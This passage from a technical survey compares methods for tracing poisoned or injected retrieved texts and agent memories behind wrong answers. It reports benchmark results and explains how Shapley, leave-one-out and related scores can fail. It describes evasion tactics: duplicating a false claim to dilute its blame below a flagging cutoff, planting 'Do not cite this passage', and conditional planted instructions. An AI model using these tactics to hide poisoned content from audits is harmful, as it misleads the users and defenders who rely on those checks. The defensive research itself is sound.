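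| Model | Natural Questions, leave-one-out | Natural Questions, Shapley | BioASQ, leave-one-out | BioASQ, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Shapley did better than leave-one-out in every comparison, by 12 to 23 points on Natural Questions and by 4 to 9 points on BioASQ, the biomedical dataset. When the task was to find the five most important documents in Natural Questions, Shapley scored between 0.74 and 0.78, while leave-one-out scored only about 0.60. Guessing would score 0.50.

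The gaps are much smaller than those in the tests with planted copies. They also depend on good estimates of the Shapley values. With 32 runs, about three times as many as leave-one-out needs, truncated Shapley sampling clearly beat leave-one-out in only one of the six comparisons (Mistral on Natural Questions). For Llama on BioASQ, sampling still scored lower than leave-one-out after 100 runs, at 0.72 compared with 0.76.

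### Redundant, complementary and chained documents

Nematov and colleagues also built small tests of how each method treats related documents. They wrote 20 questions for each of three relationships between documents, all about fictional places and people so that the model had to rely on the context. Every context contained two useful documents, A and B, followed by eight that didn't help, and they ran each question again with A and B swapped. They mostly judged the scores by inspection and discussed all the methods together, so these tests show more about the problems the methods share than about which one is better.

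In the redundancy test, documents A and B give the same information in different words. In one example, the question asks for the traditional greeting in a place called Blimpton, and both documents describe touching elbows and saying "Flurp be with you". The document placed first in the prompt consistently scored higher, and swapping A and B swapped their scores. The model copied the wording of the first document, so that document made the exact response more likely. Both wordings of the greeting would get the same correctness grade.

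In the complementarity test, each document supplies a different half of the answer. All the methods identified both documents, as did an exhaustive search. The published example is a weak test, though. The model was asked for the two functions of a magical loom and answered only that the loom "performs two functions". That response names neither function, so its likelihood can't depend much on the details in either document.

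The third test, which Nematov and colleagues call synergy, requires a chain of reasoning. One question is about the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. Document A identifies the actor as Lyra Vael, and document B gives Lyra Vael's salary. Every method scored B much higher than A, whichever came first, and the same pattern held on average across the 20 questions with all three models. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods score the document needed for the first step too low.

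But the unequal scores may be correct for the paper's value function. The response repeats the actor's name and the salary, which are both in B, so the model can predict most of the words from B alone, even without knowing that Lyra Vael is the most popular actor. A and B therefore don't contribute only jointly, which would give them equal Shapley values. In a split attack, the record that supplies the final false statement could likewise get most of the blame, while the record that makes it applicable gets little.

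Nematov and colleagues also observe that redundant and complementary documents can't be told apart by their scores alone, because the pattern is similar in both tests, with one document scoring slightly higher than the other. The same limitation gives redundant and joint harm equal Shapley values.

### A test with duplicated sentences

Chen and colleagues built an example with a ten-sentence context, in which the useful information is duplicated, alongside a harmful sentence that appears only once. The question is what the standard dose of a painkiller is under the latest protocol and who issued it. The values come from their small trained network, not from a language model's answers.

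| Sentences | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Old manual gives the dose as 5 mg | −1 | −0.8 |
| Dose is now 8 mg (two versions) | 0 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
| Gu Ning issued the change (two versions) | 0 and −0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The old 5 mg clause no longer applies | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Four unrelated sentences | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 |

Leave-one-out gives the four duplicated sentences about the same scores as the unrelated ones. If we kept only the highest-scoring sentences, we could easily lose the name of the person who issued the change. Shapley values separate all four duplicated sentences from the unrelated ones.

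Both methods give the outdated sentence by far the lowest score. It appears only once, so deleting it removes its full effect. Either method works equally well for finding the harmful item in this context, and the Shapley value helps only with the useful sentences.

Chen and colleagues designed this single example to make leave-one-out fail. With the same network on ordinary data, the two methods performed almost equally. Supporting sentences ranked above the others at a rate of 0.784 with Shapley values and 0.779 with leave-one-out on HotpotQA, and 0.773 with both on MS MARCO. Shapley scoring took about twice as long. In these datasets, either few supporting sentences have duplicates or the network doesn't treat them as duplicates.

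### A setting where leave-one-out does as well

*Agents that Matter* (2026) applies attribution to AI agents instead of retrieved texts, and finds that leave-one-out locates bottleneck agents as well as methods that test many combinations do. This doesn't contradict the *MeClear* results, because the two studies look for different things. A bottleneck, in the ordinary sense, is a part that limits the result while everything else stays in place. Changing that part alone should therefore have a visible effect, and leave-one-out measures the effect of one change at a time.

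A redundant false memory is almost the opposite of a bottleneck, since another memory can do the same damage. Agents with different jobs are less likely to be interchangeable than passages a search engine selected for their similarity to the same question. But if two agents made the same mistake and either one alone was enough to spoil the result, leave-one-out would miss both.

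## Do cheaper tests find the same items?

Sampled Shapley scores find redundant harm that leave-one-out misses, because they include contexts with several items missing. Other methods also delete several items at once, and some need far fewer model runs. If these methods find the same items, the improvement over leave-one-out comes mostly from testing more combinations of items, and how the Shapley value averages the results matters less.

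### Testing each item alone

The cheapest alternative is the reverse of leave-one-out. Instead of taking one item out of the full context, we give the model that item and nothing else. The single-text score of item i is

sᵢ = v({i})

where v is the probability of the bad output. Scoring n items takes n runs with very short prompts.

In the running example, F1 and F2 each produce the wrong date alone, so each scores 1, and G scores 0. Duplication doesn't affect these scores because the two copies are never in the prompt together. But the test misses joint harm. If the wrong date appears only when J1 and J2 are both present, each scores 0 alone, although deleting either one would repair the answer.

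The next table gives the score of each harmful item when v is the probability of the wrong date:

| Harmful items | Single-text | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, sufficient alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two, each sufficient alone | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two, both needed | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three, any two sufficient | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The single-text and leave-one-out scores use the smallest and largest coalitions in the Shapley average. Together they take only about 2n runs and detect the harm in the first three rows. In the last row, no item does harm alone and no single deletion helps, so only coalitions of intermediate size reveal the problem.

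Correctness grades from 0 to 1 don't suit the single-text test because F1 alone and an irrelevant passage alone both get a 0, the latter because the model can't answer from it. The test needs either the probability of a known bad output or a scale on which a false answer scores lower than no answer.

Wang and colleagues used the probability. In their tests with five planted texts, the single-text score reached a precision of 0.87 on Natural Questions in 1.8 seconds, while sampled Shapley with ten orderings reached 0.82 in 152 seconds. Even with 20 orderings, Shapley's precision was never more than 0.02 higher than the single-text score's on any of the six datasets, and it took 100 to 800 times as long.

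These attacks suit the test because almost every planted text can mislead the model on its own. To try the opposite case, Wang and colleagues wrote pairs of texts that work only together. In one pair, the first text says that Bob's favorite phrase is "No idea", and the second tells the model to answer a certain question with Bob's favorite phrase. In the other pair, the first text attributes a true answer to Wikipedia and a false one to an entertainment magazine, and the second tells the model to trust the magazine. They used GPT-4o-mini without access to its token probabilities, so they measured how closely the wording of each new answer matched the bad answer.

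The single-text score ranked only 14% of the planted texts in its top five for the Bob pair, and 36% for the magazine pair. The magazine figure may be higher because one of the magazine texts contains the false answer. TracLLM, Wang and colleagues' method, found 95% and 91% under the same conditions.

### Removing items in pairs

Deleting two items at a time is the most direct way to expose a redundant pair. Gao and colleagues do this for planted memories. Their value function measures how closely the model's response matches the one the attacker wanted. Let dᵢ be the drop in that match when item i is missing, and dᵢⱼ the drop when i and j are both missing. They combine the three effects into an interaction signal:

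Ωᵢⱼ = dᵢ + dⱼ − dᵢⱼ

For F1 and F2, both single effects are 0 and the joint effect is 1, so Ω is −1. Two zeros have hidden one large effect. For J1 and J2 all three effects are 1, so Ω is +1. This is the same interaction score that Yang and colleagues compute, but for one coalition only, the one with all the other items. (The signs are the reverse of those in the earlier table because the value now measures support for a bad answer.)

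Results from Gao and colleagues suggest that leave-one-out can detect attacks split across several records, although they introduced the pair measure because they thought removing a single record wouldn't be enough to expose such attacks. Removing the planted pair lowered the match by 0.478 on average, and Ω averaged +0.176, so the two single removals must have lowered it by 0.654 in total, or about 0.33 each. That is more than the 0.266 they measured for attacks that use only one record. These are joint attacks, so the result is consistent with the arithmetic for joint harm. Pair removal would add more for redundant attacks.

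They also knew which pair to remove. An investigator who doesn't know has to try every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 runs in addition to the n + 1 for leave-one-out, for a total of 29 runs for seven items, 211 for twenty and 1,276 for fifty. Sampling 16 orderings takes at most 98, 306 and 786 runs for the same numbers of items, so trying every pair takes fewer runs for short contexts but more for long ones.

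In the redundant *MeClear* cases, deleting both planted memories restores the clean context. A search over all pairs would therefore always include a deletion that works, and it would need less than half as many runs as the Shapley sample. Yang and colleagues didn't use this search as a baseline.

It would miss a third copy, though, and trying larger groups soon becomes impractical. Wang and colleagues planted five texts among 50, and removing them by trying every group of five would take about 2.1 million runs.

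### Fitting a model to random coalitions

Random coalitions leave out many items at once without requiring us to choose which group to test. ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses them in three steps:

1. Draw coalitions at random and find the value of each.
2. Fit a linear model, v(S) ≈ b + (sum of aᵢ over the items i in S), choosing the coefficients that minimize the squared errors plus a penalty α · (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).
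3. Use aᵢ as the score of item i.

The penalty, known as the Lasso, sets weak coefficients to exactly 0. This sparsity is reasonable if only a few items affect the answer. Unlike Kernel SHAP, ContextCite gives all sampled coalitions the same weight, so its coefficients are not estimates of Shapley values.

If the model is fitted without the penalty to all eight coalitions of the running example, each coefficient is the average grade with the item minus the average grade without it. Only {G} has a grade of 1, so G scores 1/4 − 0 = 1/4, and F1 and F2 each score 0 − 1/4 = −1/4. These scores have the same signs as the Shapley values, which are 1/3 for G and −1/6 for each of F1 and F2.

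In general, this fit gives the unweighted average of all an item's marginal contributions, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. When r harmful items are interchangeable, adding one lowers the value only in coalitions that contain none of the others, which make up 1/2ʳ⁻¹ of all coalitions. Its Banzhaf value is therefore −Δ/2ʳ⁻¹, while its Shapley value is −Δ/r. Both are −Δ/2 for two such items, but for five the Banzhaf value is −Δ/16 and the Shapley value is −Δ/5.

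The redundant cases in *MeClear* all have two copies, so we would expect the two kinds of average to perform about equally there, and they did:

| Method | Model runs for seven memories | Flagged all planted memories | Flagged exactly those | Answer repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8 | 64.1% | 34.2% | 56.8% |
| ContextCite | 32 | 81.2% | 43.5% | 81.5% |
| ProxySPEX | 32 | 76.8% | 54.2% | 77.3% |
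| MeClear (Shapley, 16 orderings) | about 64 | 86.7% | 47.0% | 82.3% |

ContextCite repaired nearly as many answers as MeClear with half the model runs. It beat leave-one-out by 24.7 points and MeClear did so by 25.5, so most of MeClear's improvement comes from deleting several memories at once, not from the Shapley weights. Yang and colleagues report that the confidence interval for the difference between MeClear and ContextCite includes zero on every measure. This doesn't prove the methods are equal, because MeClear flagged every planted memory in 5.5% more of the cases and a larger test might confirm that difference.

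With more copies, the Shapley weights may matter more. Wang and colleagues ran ContextCite with 500 random coalitions per output. On the long documents with five planted instructions, its precision was 0.72 to 0.90, slightly better than Shapley with five orderings. But when they gave both methods more time on ten of those documents, Shapley did better. One possible reason is that equal weighting dilutes the effect of five copies about three times as much as Shapley weighting does.

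ProxySPEX also scores items by fitting a model to sampled coalitions, but its model includes interactions. Yang and colleagues allowed interactions between two memories. A model of that kind has the form

v(S) ≈ b + (sum of aᵢ over items in S) + (sum of bᵢⱼ over pairs in S)

Suppose G is always in the context and v is the probability of the wrong date. For the redundant pair, the coefficients are 1 for F1, 1 for F2 and −1 for the two together. For the joint pair, they are 0, 0 and +1. A linear fit without pair terms gives all four items a coefficient of 1/2, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of harm. With seven memories, including the pair terms means estimating 29 coefficients from the same 32 coalitions, which can work only if most of them are close to zero.

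ProxySPEX identified the exact set of planted memories in 54.2% of cases, compared with 47.0% for MeClear. It flagged fewer harmless memories (0.41 per case, compared with 0.62), but it also missed more harmful ones, and its repair rate was 5 points lower. It may be the better choice for someone who plans to correct the stored records and wants few false alarms. MeClear and ContextCite were better at repairing the current answer.

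### Searching by groups

In a context of 200 passages, even a modest sample of orderings takes thousands of runs. TracLLM reduces the number by scoring groups of passages first. To find the K texts most responsible for an output, it works as follows:

1. Split the context in half repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
2. Score each group as if it were one item.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the others.
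4. Split each remaining group in half and score the new groups.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every remaining group contains one text.

With K = 5 and 200 texts, the search starts with eight groups of 25 and reaches single texts after six rounds of scoring. If each round samples 20 orderings, the search needs at most 1,052 runs, compared with 3,982 for scoring all 200 texts separately. It also leaves discarded texts out of later prompts, so the model reads about a tenth as much text. For one context of 40,000 words, Wang and colleagues estimated that ordinary Shapley sampling took 18 times as long as TracLLM.

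A group search can discard a harmful text before testing it alone. Wang and colleagues prove that this won't happen if the scores are Shapley values, K is at least the number of responsible texts, and either any one of those texts is enough to produce the output or all of them are needed. In both cases, every group without a responsible text has a Shapley value of 0, and every group with at least one has a positive value. The proof doesn't cover cases in between, such as when any two of three texts are enough, and it assumes exact values, while TracLLM estimates them by sampling.

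TracLLM also scores each item by the mean of the largest 20% of its marginal contributions, rather than the mean of all of them. Wang and colleagues argue that the other contributions mostly dilute the score. For example, each item in a joint pair contributes nothing in half of the orderings. One of five redundant copies has a Shapley value of 0.2, but the mean of its top 20% from 20 orderings would be about 0.8.

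On Natural Questions with five malicious texts, this change raised precision from 0.78 to 0.90. On long documents with three planted instructions, the gain was slight. The resulting scores are no longer Shapley values, don't add up to the total change in v, and are biased upward. If a harmless item's contributions are normally distributed around zero, the largest fifth average 1.4 standard deviations above zero. This bias would be a serious problem for correctness grades from a few sampled answers, which are much noisier than the probabilities Wang and colleagues used.

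The last part of TracLLM runs the group search separately with single-text, leave-one-out and Shapley scores. It doubles the leave-one-out scores, because they tend to be smaller, and gives each text the highest of its three scores. Combining them makes sense because single-text scores find redundant texts, while leave-one-out finds texts that have their effect only together.

The next table compares the methods on the tests with five planted texts. Each cell gives precision, then seconds per output.

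| Dataset | Single-text | ContextCite | Shapley, 20 orderings | TracLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.94, 4 s | 0.72, 411 s | 0.95, 1,876 s | 0.94, 404 s |
| NarrativeQA | 0.95, 5 s | 0.78, 648 s | 0.93, 4,280 s | 0.96, 645 s |
| QMSum | 0.98, 4 s | 0.90, 362 s | 0.98, 1,703 s | 0.98, 359 s |
| Natural Questions | 0.87, 2 s | 0.83, 180 s | 0.89, 304 s | 0.89, 144 s |
| HotpotQA | 0.77, 2 s | 0.74, 170 s | 0.78, 282 s | 0.80, 135 s |
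| MS MARCO | 0.75, 2 s | 0.74, 102 s | 0.76, 206 s | 0.78, 96 s |

TracLLM matches the larger Shapley sample in between a seventh and half of the time. But the single-text score comes within 0.03 of TracLLM on every dataset and is about 50 to 120 times faster. TracLLM's extra computation helps more when there are fewer planted texts. With only one planted text, TracLLM found 93% of the planted instructions and 92% of the false passages, compared with 84% and 78% for the single-text score.

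Wang and colleagues also checked whether deleting TracLLM's top five texts stopped the attack. With three planted instructions per document, deletion cut the attacks' success rate from 77–96% to at most 3%. With three false passages, the rate on Natural Questions fell from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% they measured without any attack. In another test, they planted three malicious records among the 50 that a healthcare agent retrieved from its memory. Deleting five records cut the success rates of five attacks from 74–93% to 0–7%.

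If there may be more than five harmful texts, one can delete the top five, check whether the output changes, and run the search again if it doesn't. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.11 searches on average and reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

### Asking a model to judge the texts

All the methods so far run the model on altered contexts. Asking a language model which texts are responsible takes much less computation. Yang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-Plus, and deleting the memories it chose repaired 43.6% of the answers, fewer than leave-one-out did. This isn't surprising, since a model that reads two dates for a private trip often has no way to know which one is wrong.

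Finding the texts behind a known output is easier. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to cite the passages that supported the bad answer, its precision on the false passages was 0.77 to 0.88, about as good as TracLLM's. But precision fell to between 0.37 and 0.55 after they added "Do not cite this passage" to each malicious text. An attacker who can plant a false claim can also plant this instruction, so these citations aren't reliable evidence after an attack.

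MaxShapley, the credit-sharing method of Patel and colleagues, also relies on a model's judgment, but it calculates exact Shapley values from the results. As described earlier, a coalition's value for each key point of the answer is the rating of its best source. Its total value is

v(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ · maxᵢ∈S rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well source i supports key point j, and wⱼ is the weight of the point. Once the ratings exist, no coalition needs another model run.

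The exact calculation is easy when only the best source counts. It starts by sorting the ratings for each key point from lowest to highest. With ratings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the first 0.2 is split equally among all three sources, the next 0.3 is split equally between the better two, and the last 0.4 goes to the best one, so the Shapley values are about 0.07, 0.22 and 0.62. Each source's total is the weighted sum of its values over the key points.

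Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions with six sources each. On the MuSiQue questions, its top sources had an overlap of 0.88 with those human annotators had marked as relevant. MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens needed by the exact Shapley calculation with regenerated answers. Kernel SHAP needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for a similar overlap. On the other two datasets, MaxShapley agreed with the annotators better than the exact calculation did. Patel and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent grading of the regenerated answers. In one example, two answers a human reader would consider equivalent received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0.

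These tests measured credit for useful sources, and the value function can't detect some kinds of harm. Ratings can't be negative, and adding a source can't lower the highest rating for a key point, so no source can get a negative score. To find harmful items, we would have to apply MaxShapley to an answer already known to be wrong and treat the highest scores as suspicious. Two copies of a false claim would then share the blame equally, as they should.

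The scores would miss joint harm because the model rates each source separately. If J1 and J2 support the false claim only in combination, both can get a rating of 0, and then so does the pair. The scores would also miss a passage that confuses the answering model without stating the false claim. A source that does state the claim gets blamed even if it didn't affect the answer, because the ratings measure only what a text supports.

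## When does a Shapley score mislead?

A sampled Shapley score can be wrong because the sample is small. Even an exact score can mislead, because it averages an item's effect over many contexts, while the model answered from only one of them.

### Many copies of one false claim

Suppose the context contains g interchangeable useful items and r copies of a false claim. The grade is 1 if the model has at least one useful item and no false one, and 0 otherwise. In a random ordering, a given copy lowers the grade only if two things happen:

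- A useful item comes first among the g + r items, which has probability g/(g + r). If a copy comes first, the grade stays at 0 throughout.
- The given copy comes before the other r − 1 copies, which has probability 1/r.

The two events are independent, so each copy scores

φ = −g / (r(g + r))

The running example has g = 1 and r = 2, which again gives −1/6. The last column of the table shows the simpler case where the model can answer correctly without any retrieved items. Each copy there scores −Δ/r, with Δ = 1.

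| Copies of the false claim | One useful item | Five useful items | Model already knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.500 | −0.833 | −1.000 |
| 2 | −0.167 | −0.357 | −0.500 |
| 4 | −0.050 | −0.139 | −0.250 |
| 8 | −0.014 | −0.048 | −0.125 |
| 20 | −0.002 | −0.010 | −0.050 |

Yang and colleagues flag only scores below −0.05. With one useful item, four copies of a harmful item are enough to avoid being flagged. With five useful items it takes eight copies, and if the model already knows the answer it takes 20. The *MeClear* tests never planted more than two false memories, so they couldn't show this problem.

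Duplicating a false item splits its negative Shapley score among the copies and also shrinks the total. With one useful item, a single false item scores −1/2, while four copies score −1/5 in total. Each extra copy makes it more likely that a false item is added before the useful one, after which no later item can lower the grade.

Sampling orderings makes the result erratic. With four copies and 16 sampled orderings, a copy is flagged if it does harm in at least one ordering. A given copy is flagged 56% of the time, but all four are flagged only 8% of the time, and any copy left in the context still spoils the answer.

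The ranking is still correct, since every copy has a negative score and every useful item scores 1/(g + r). The fixed cutoff therefore causes the error, and methods that take the lowest-scoring items avoid it. Counting a false answer as −1 instead of 0 also helps, because each of the four copies then scores −0.3. Averaging only the most harmful fifth of a copy's contributions, as Wang and colleagues do, would change its score from −0.05 to −0.25.

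Another option is to score similar items as a group. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) proposes Cluster Shapley, which embeds each document, groups documents with close embeddings, and calculates Shapley values for the groups. The method is meant to save model runs, but it would also combine the blame that was split among the copies. If the four copies form one group, that group scores −1/2.

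Embeddings may group texts by subject rather than by what they claim. G, F1 and F2 in the running example are all about John's trip to Italy and differ mainly in the month. If all three end up in one group, its score is v(N) − v(∅) = 0, which hides the harm. It would be safer to group items by the answer the model gives with each one alone in the context, which takes one short run per item.

Low scores for duplicates can be desirable. *Fair Document Valuation* discusses how to share a platform's revenue among the people who wrote its sources, and presents the penalty for redundancy as an advantage because writers then earn little by posting the same content again. When the content is harmful, the same penalty helps the attacker, since each extra copy lowers the blame assigned to every other copy.

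A Shapley score also depends on which features the analyst counts as separate players. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), the best-known general criticism of Shapley explanations, shows this for a model's input features, such as a person's age or income. If the analyst adds a feature C that always equals an existing feature B, the model's predictions on real data stay the same, but the scores of B and of an unrelated feature A both change. With retrieved text, the analyst makes the same decision when splitting documents into items. Two false sentences next to G score −1/2 as a single passage, but −1/6 each, or −1/3 in total, as separate items, even though the prompt is the same.

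### When help and harm cancel out

An item can help in some contexts and do harm in others. Suppose a user asks an agent how much a trip cost, and the agent retrieves three true records. A is a flight receipt for $300, B is a hotel receipt for $200, and X is a card payment of $500 to the travel agency that sold both. The right answer is $500, but the model adds up every amount in its context.

| Records in the context | Model's answer | v |
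|---|---|---|
| none | no answer | 0 |
| A | $300 | 0 |
| B | $200 | 0 |
| X | $500 | 1 |
| A, B | $500 | 1 |
| A, X | $800 | 0 |
| B, X | $700 | 0 |
| A, B, X | $1,000 | 0 |

Leave-one-out scores X at −1 and the two receipts, A and B, at 0. Deleting X repairs the answer, and no other single deletion does. The Shapley value of X is 0, because X contributes +1 to the empty context and −1 to the context with both receipts, with equal weight. A and B also have Shapley values of 0. This is the reverse of the running example, in which leave-one-out scored every item at 0 and the Shapley values had the right signs.

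The score can even be positive. If the model also correctly treated X as the total whenever it was given only one receipt, X would score +1/3, although deleting it would still repair the answer. Sampling more orderings would not correct this, because these are already the exact Shapley values. Yang and colleagues also calculate leave-one-out scores, but their system uses only the Shapley estimates to choose what to flag, so it would ignore the leave-one-out evidence against X. Cancellation may explain some of the 22 answers that leave-one-out repaired and *MeClear* did not, but so could sampling error.

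Three papers from 2023 prove that such cases exist for the features of a classifier. In these papers, a feature is relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible rule that explains the prediction. X is relevant in this sense because X together with either receipt always produces a wrong total, and neither record in such a pair is enough alone. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in functions of any number of yes-or-no inputs. These proofs don't establish how often the problem occurs in practice.

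Cancellation can also happen across questions. *Fair Document Valuation* averages each document's value over many queries, and notes that positive values then offset an isolated negative one. Averaging is reasonable for paying authors, but it would hide a document that helps with nine questions and leads to a dangerous answer on the tenth.

### Contexts that the system never produces

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces such errors to the coalitions that a Shapley score averages over. Game theory lets any group of players form a coalition, but the paper argues that an explanation should leave some sets of features out of the average.

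A retriever that always returns five items never gives the model fewer. Yet four fifths of each Shapley score for a five-item context comes from comparing two contexts that each have at most four items. In the smallest of these, the model answers from what it learned in training. In the running example, F1 and F2 each score −1/6 if the model can't give the date without documents, but −1/2 if it can. The full context, the wrong answer and the effect of every deletion from {G, F1, F2} that leaves G in place are the same in both cases. The scores differ only because the model answers differently with an empty context, which no user sees. An instruction to answer only from the documents could also change the scores by changing that answer.

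Kumar and colleagues describe a Shapley explanation as an account of why the output differs from some reference output. For retrieved text, that reference is the answer with no retrieval, which also fails in the running example. Someone investigating the error wants to know why the answer was wrong instead of right, which requires a different comparison.

They also object that removing features can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. Suppose a dataset's third column is always the product of the first two. To test the first two alone, some methods fill the third with values from other rows, so the model receives a combination that can't exist. In an earlier study, Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

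A planted text could similarly include an instruction to ignore it unless the prompt contains 20 passages. In a 20-item context that would otherwise give the right answer, adding the text does harm only when it goes in last. Its Shapley value is therefore −1/20, or exactly −0.05, which is not below the cutoff, but its leave-one-out score is −1.

The objection that deletion creates unrealistic inputs is weaker for retrieved documents than for columns of data. A prompt with three passages instead of ten is ordinary, even if this particular system never sends one. Deletion causes more trouble when one text depends on another. A document in the tests by Nematov and colleagues begins "It also has the ability", and the model can't resolve "It" without the preceding document.

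Small contexts are also necessary, since only {G} reveals the harm in the running example. If we excluded every context that the retriever wouldn't produce, we would lose even the leave-one-out comparison.

### Where an item appears in the prompt

The notation v(S) does not specify the order in which the model reads the items, but that order can change the answer and the scores, as it did in the redundancy test by Nematov and colleagues.

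Take a context with G and F1, and suppose the model believes whichever date it reads first. G alone gives a grade of 1, and F1 alone or an empty context gives 0. The scores then depend on the order in the prompt:

| Order in the prompt | v with both items | Shapley value of G | Shapley value of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G first | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F1 first | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Random, averaged | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 |

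With a fixed order, the score measures a text's effect in the position where the retriever put it. A fixed order is the right choice for finding what caused a particular answer, because the model read the texts in that order. A low score still doesn't show that a text is safe. F1 scores 0 when it comes second, but it could spoil the next answer if the retriever ranks it first.

If we shuffle the items and average over many orders, the score measures the effect of an item's text without favoring any position. This is more useful for judging a stored record that may appear anywhere in later prompts. By additivity, the shuffled score is the average of the fixed-order scores, as the last row of the table shows. But each coalition now needs several runs, because storing the grade from a single shuffle adds noise from the random order.

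Even with a fixed order, deleting an item shifts the ones after it. If we delete the first of ten passages, the other nine move up by one, so the change in the grade combines the effect of losing that passage with the effect of moving the rest. Leave-one-out has the same problem. Putting a neutral passage in the gap would hold the positions steady, but the filler might itself affect the model's output.

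### Blame without necessity

A Shapley score can be large for an item whose removal would change nothing. Lei You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, proves this with two players. The setting is a company that runs several AI models and wants to know which of them it could switch off. Models M1 and M2 give identical outputs. Either one alone achieves a score of 1, both together also achieve 1, and having neither achieves 0:

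v(∅) = 0, v({M1}) = v({M2}) = v({M1, M2}) = 1

M1 goes in first in half of the orderings and adds 1, and in the other half it adds 0, so its Shapley value is 1/2. M2 has the same value. Yet the company could switch off either model without loss. Lei You concludes that Shapley values are suited to sharing rewards but fail to detect redundancy.

The alternative in that paper measures the part of a model's behavior that no weighted mix of the other models can reproduce. In a test with a dominant model, a copy of it and a niche specialist, Shapley values gave the copy high credit and the specialist little. The new measure gave the copy almost no credit and ranked the specialist as the most distinctive. But like leave-one-out, it can give no credit to either of two models that duplicate each other. M1 and M2 each score 0 when compared with the other, and a company that switched off both because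 of those scores would lose everything they did.

The score of 1/2 misleads if we want to know whether we can remove one item safely, or whether removing it would repair the answer. It is useful when we pay two authors who supplied the same fact, or when we look for every text that could have caused an error. In the running example, getting the right date requires removing both F1 and F2. Neither is necessary for the wrong date, so a score that marked only necessary items would miss them both.

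Kumar and colleagues argue that people usually prefer necessary causes when they explain an event. They borrow an example of beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the temperature is the better explanation, because the wings wouldn't have grown long without it but would have with only one of the mutations. If we set v to 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, the temperature has a Shapley value of 2/3 and each mutation has 1/6. Leave-one-out gives 1 to the temperature and 0 to each mutation, which matches the preferred explanation. One could reply that the Shapley value also ranks the temperature first, and that it gives the mutations nonzero scores.

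Another criticism is that Shapley values don't show people what to do, because each value averages many comparisons and the effect of a specific change, such as deleting one item, is only one of them. Readers can easily miss this. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood Shapley-based explanations but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. Another study they cite found no evidence that the explanations helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

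Some critics conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of importance, but allow that the scores may have a clear interpretation in narrow settings. Finding harmful items is closer to such a setting than explaining a whole model is, because a proposed deletion can be tested by running the model once more.

Some critics doubt the additivity axiom because the sum of two games often has no useful meaning. This objection is weaker here because log-likelihoods and grades can be sums of meaningful parts.

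### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, which came up earlier in connection with ContextCite, gives every coalition the same weight:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all coalitions without i. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, proposed it for scoring training data, where random variation between training runs makes every v(S) noisy. It satisfies all of Shapley's axioms except efficiency. They argue that this loss matters little for finding bad data, which requires only a ranking.

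"Data Banzhaf" compares methods by their safety margin, the smallest total error in the values of v that could reverse the ranking of two items. By its formulas, the Shapley value's margin for 20 items is about 13 times that of leave-one-out, and the Banzhaf value's is 512 times. For seven items, the margins are 3.7 and 5.7 times that of leave-one-out. An error changes a score most when it falls on a coalition with a large weight, and the Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight.

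The guarantee covers only pairs of items whose effects differ by at least a minimum amount at every coalition size. A redundant harmful item doesn't meet this condition, because it has no more effect than a harmless item when its copy and all the other items are present. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the Banzhaf value is safer when harmful items are redundant.

In one experiment, Wang and Jia scored 20 images, five of them mislabeled, in five training runs that differed only in random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out. The method with the most stable rankings wasn't always the best at finding errors. When Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets, the Banzhaf value was best at detecting the wrong labels in six, the Shapley value in three, a variant of the Shapley value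 in three and leave-one-out in one.

The Banzhaf value is also easy to estimate. We draw coalitions at random and subtract the average value of those without the item from the average value of those with it. Every run helps score all n items. Wang and Jia prove that no other score in this family has an estimator of this form.

Giving every subset of the other items equal weight nearly removes the influence of the empty context. In a 20-item context, the comparison that adds an item to an empty context has a weight of 1/524,288, compared with 1/20 in the Shapley value. But the weight of the leave-one-out comparison falls by the same amount, so the score mostly describes an item's effect in contexts of about ten items.

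Whether the Banzhaf value resists dilution better than the Shapley value depends on the number of useful items. In the setting with g useful items and r false copies, each copy has a Banzhaf value of −(1 − 2⁻ᵍ)/2ʳ⁻¹. With one useful item, this value rises above the −0.05 cutoff at five copies, one more than with the Shapley value. With five useful items, it does so at six copies, two fewer than with the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value does not fix cancellation. The card payment in the trip example still scores 0 because it helps in one coalition and harms in another.

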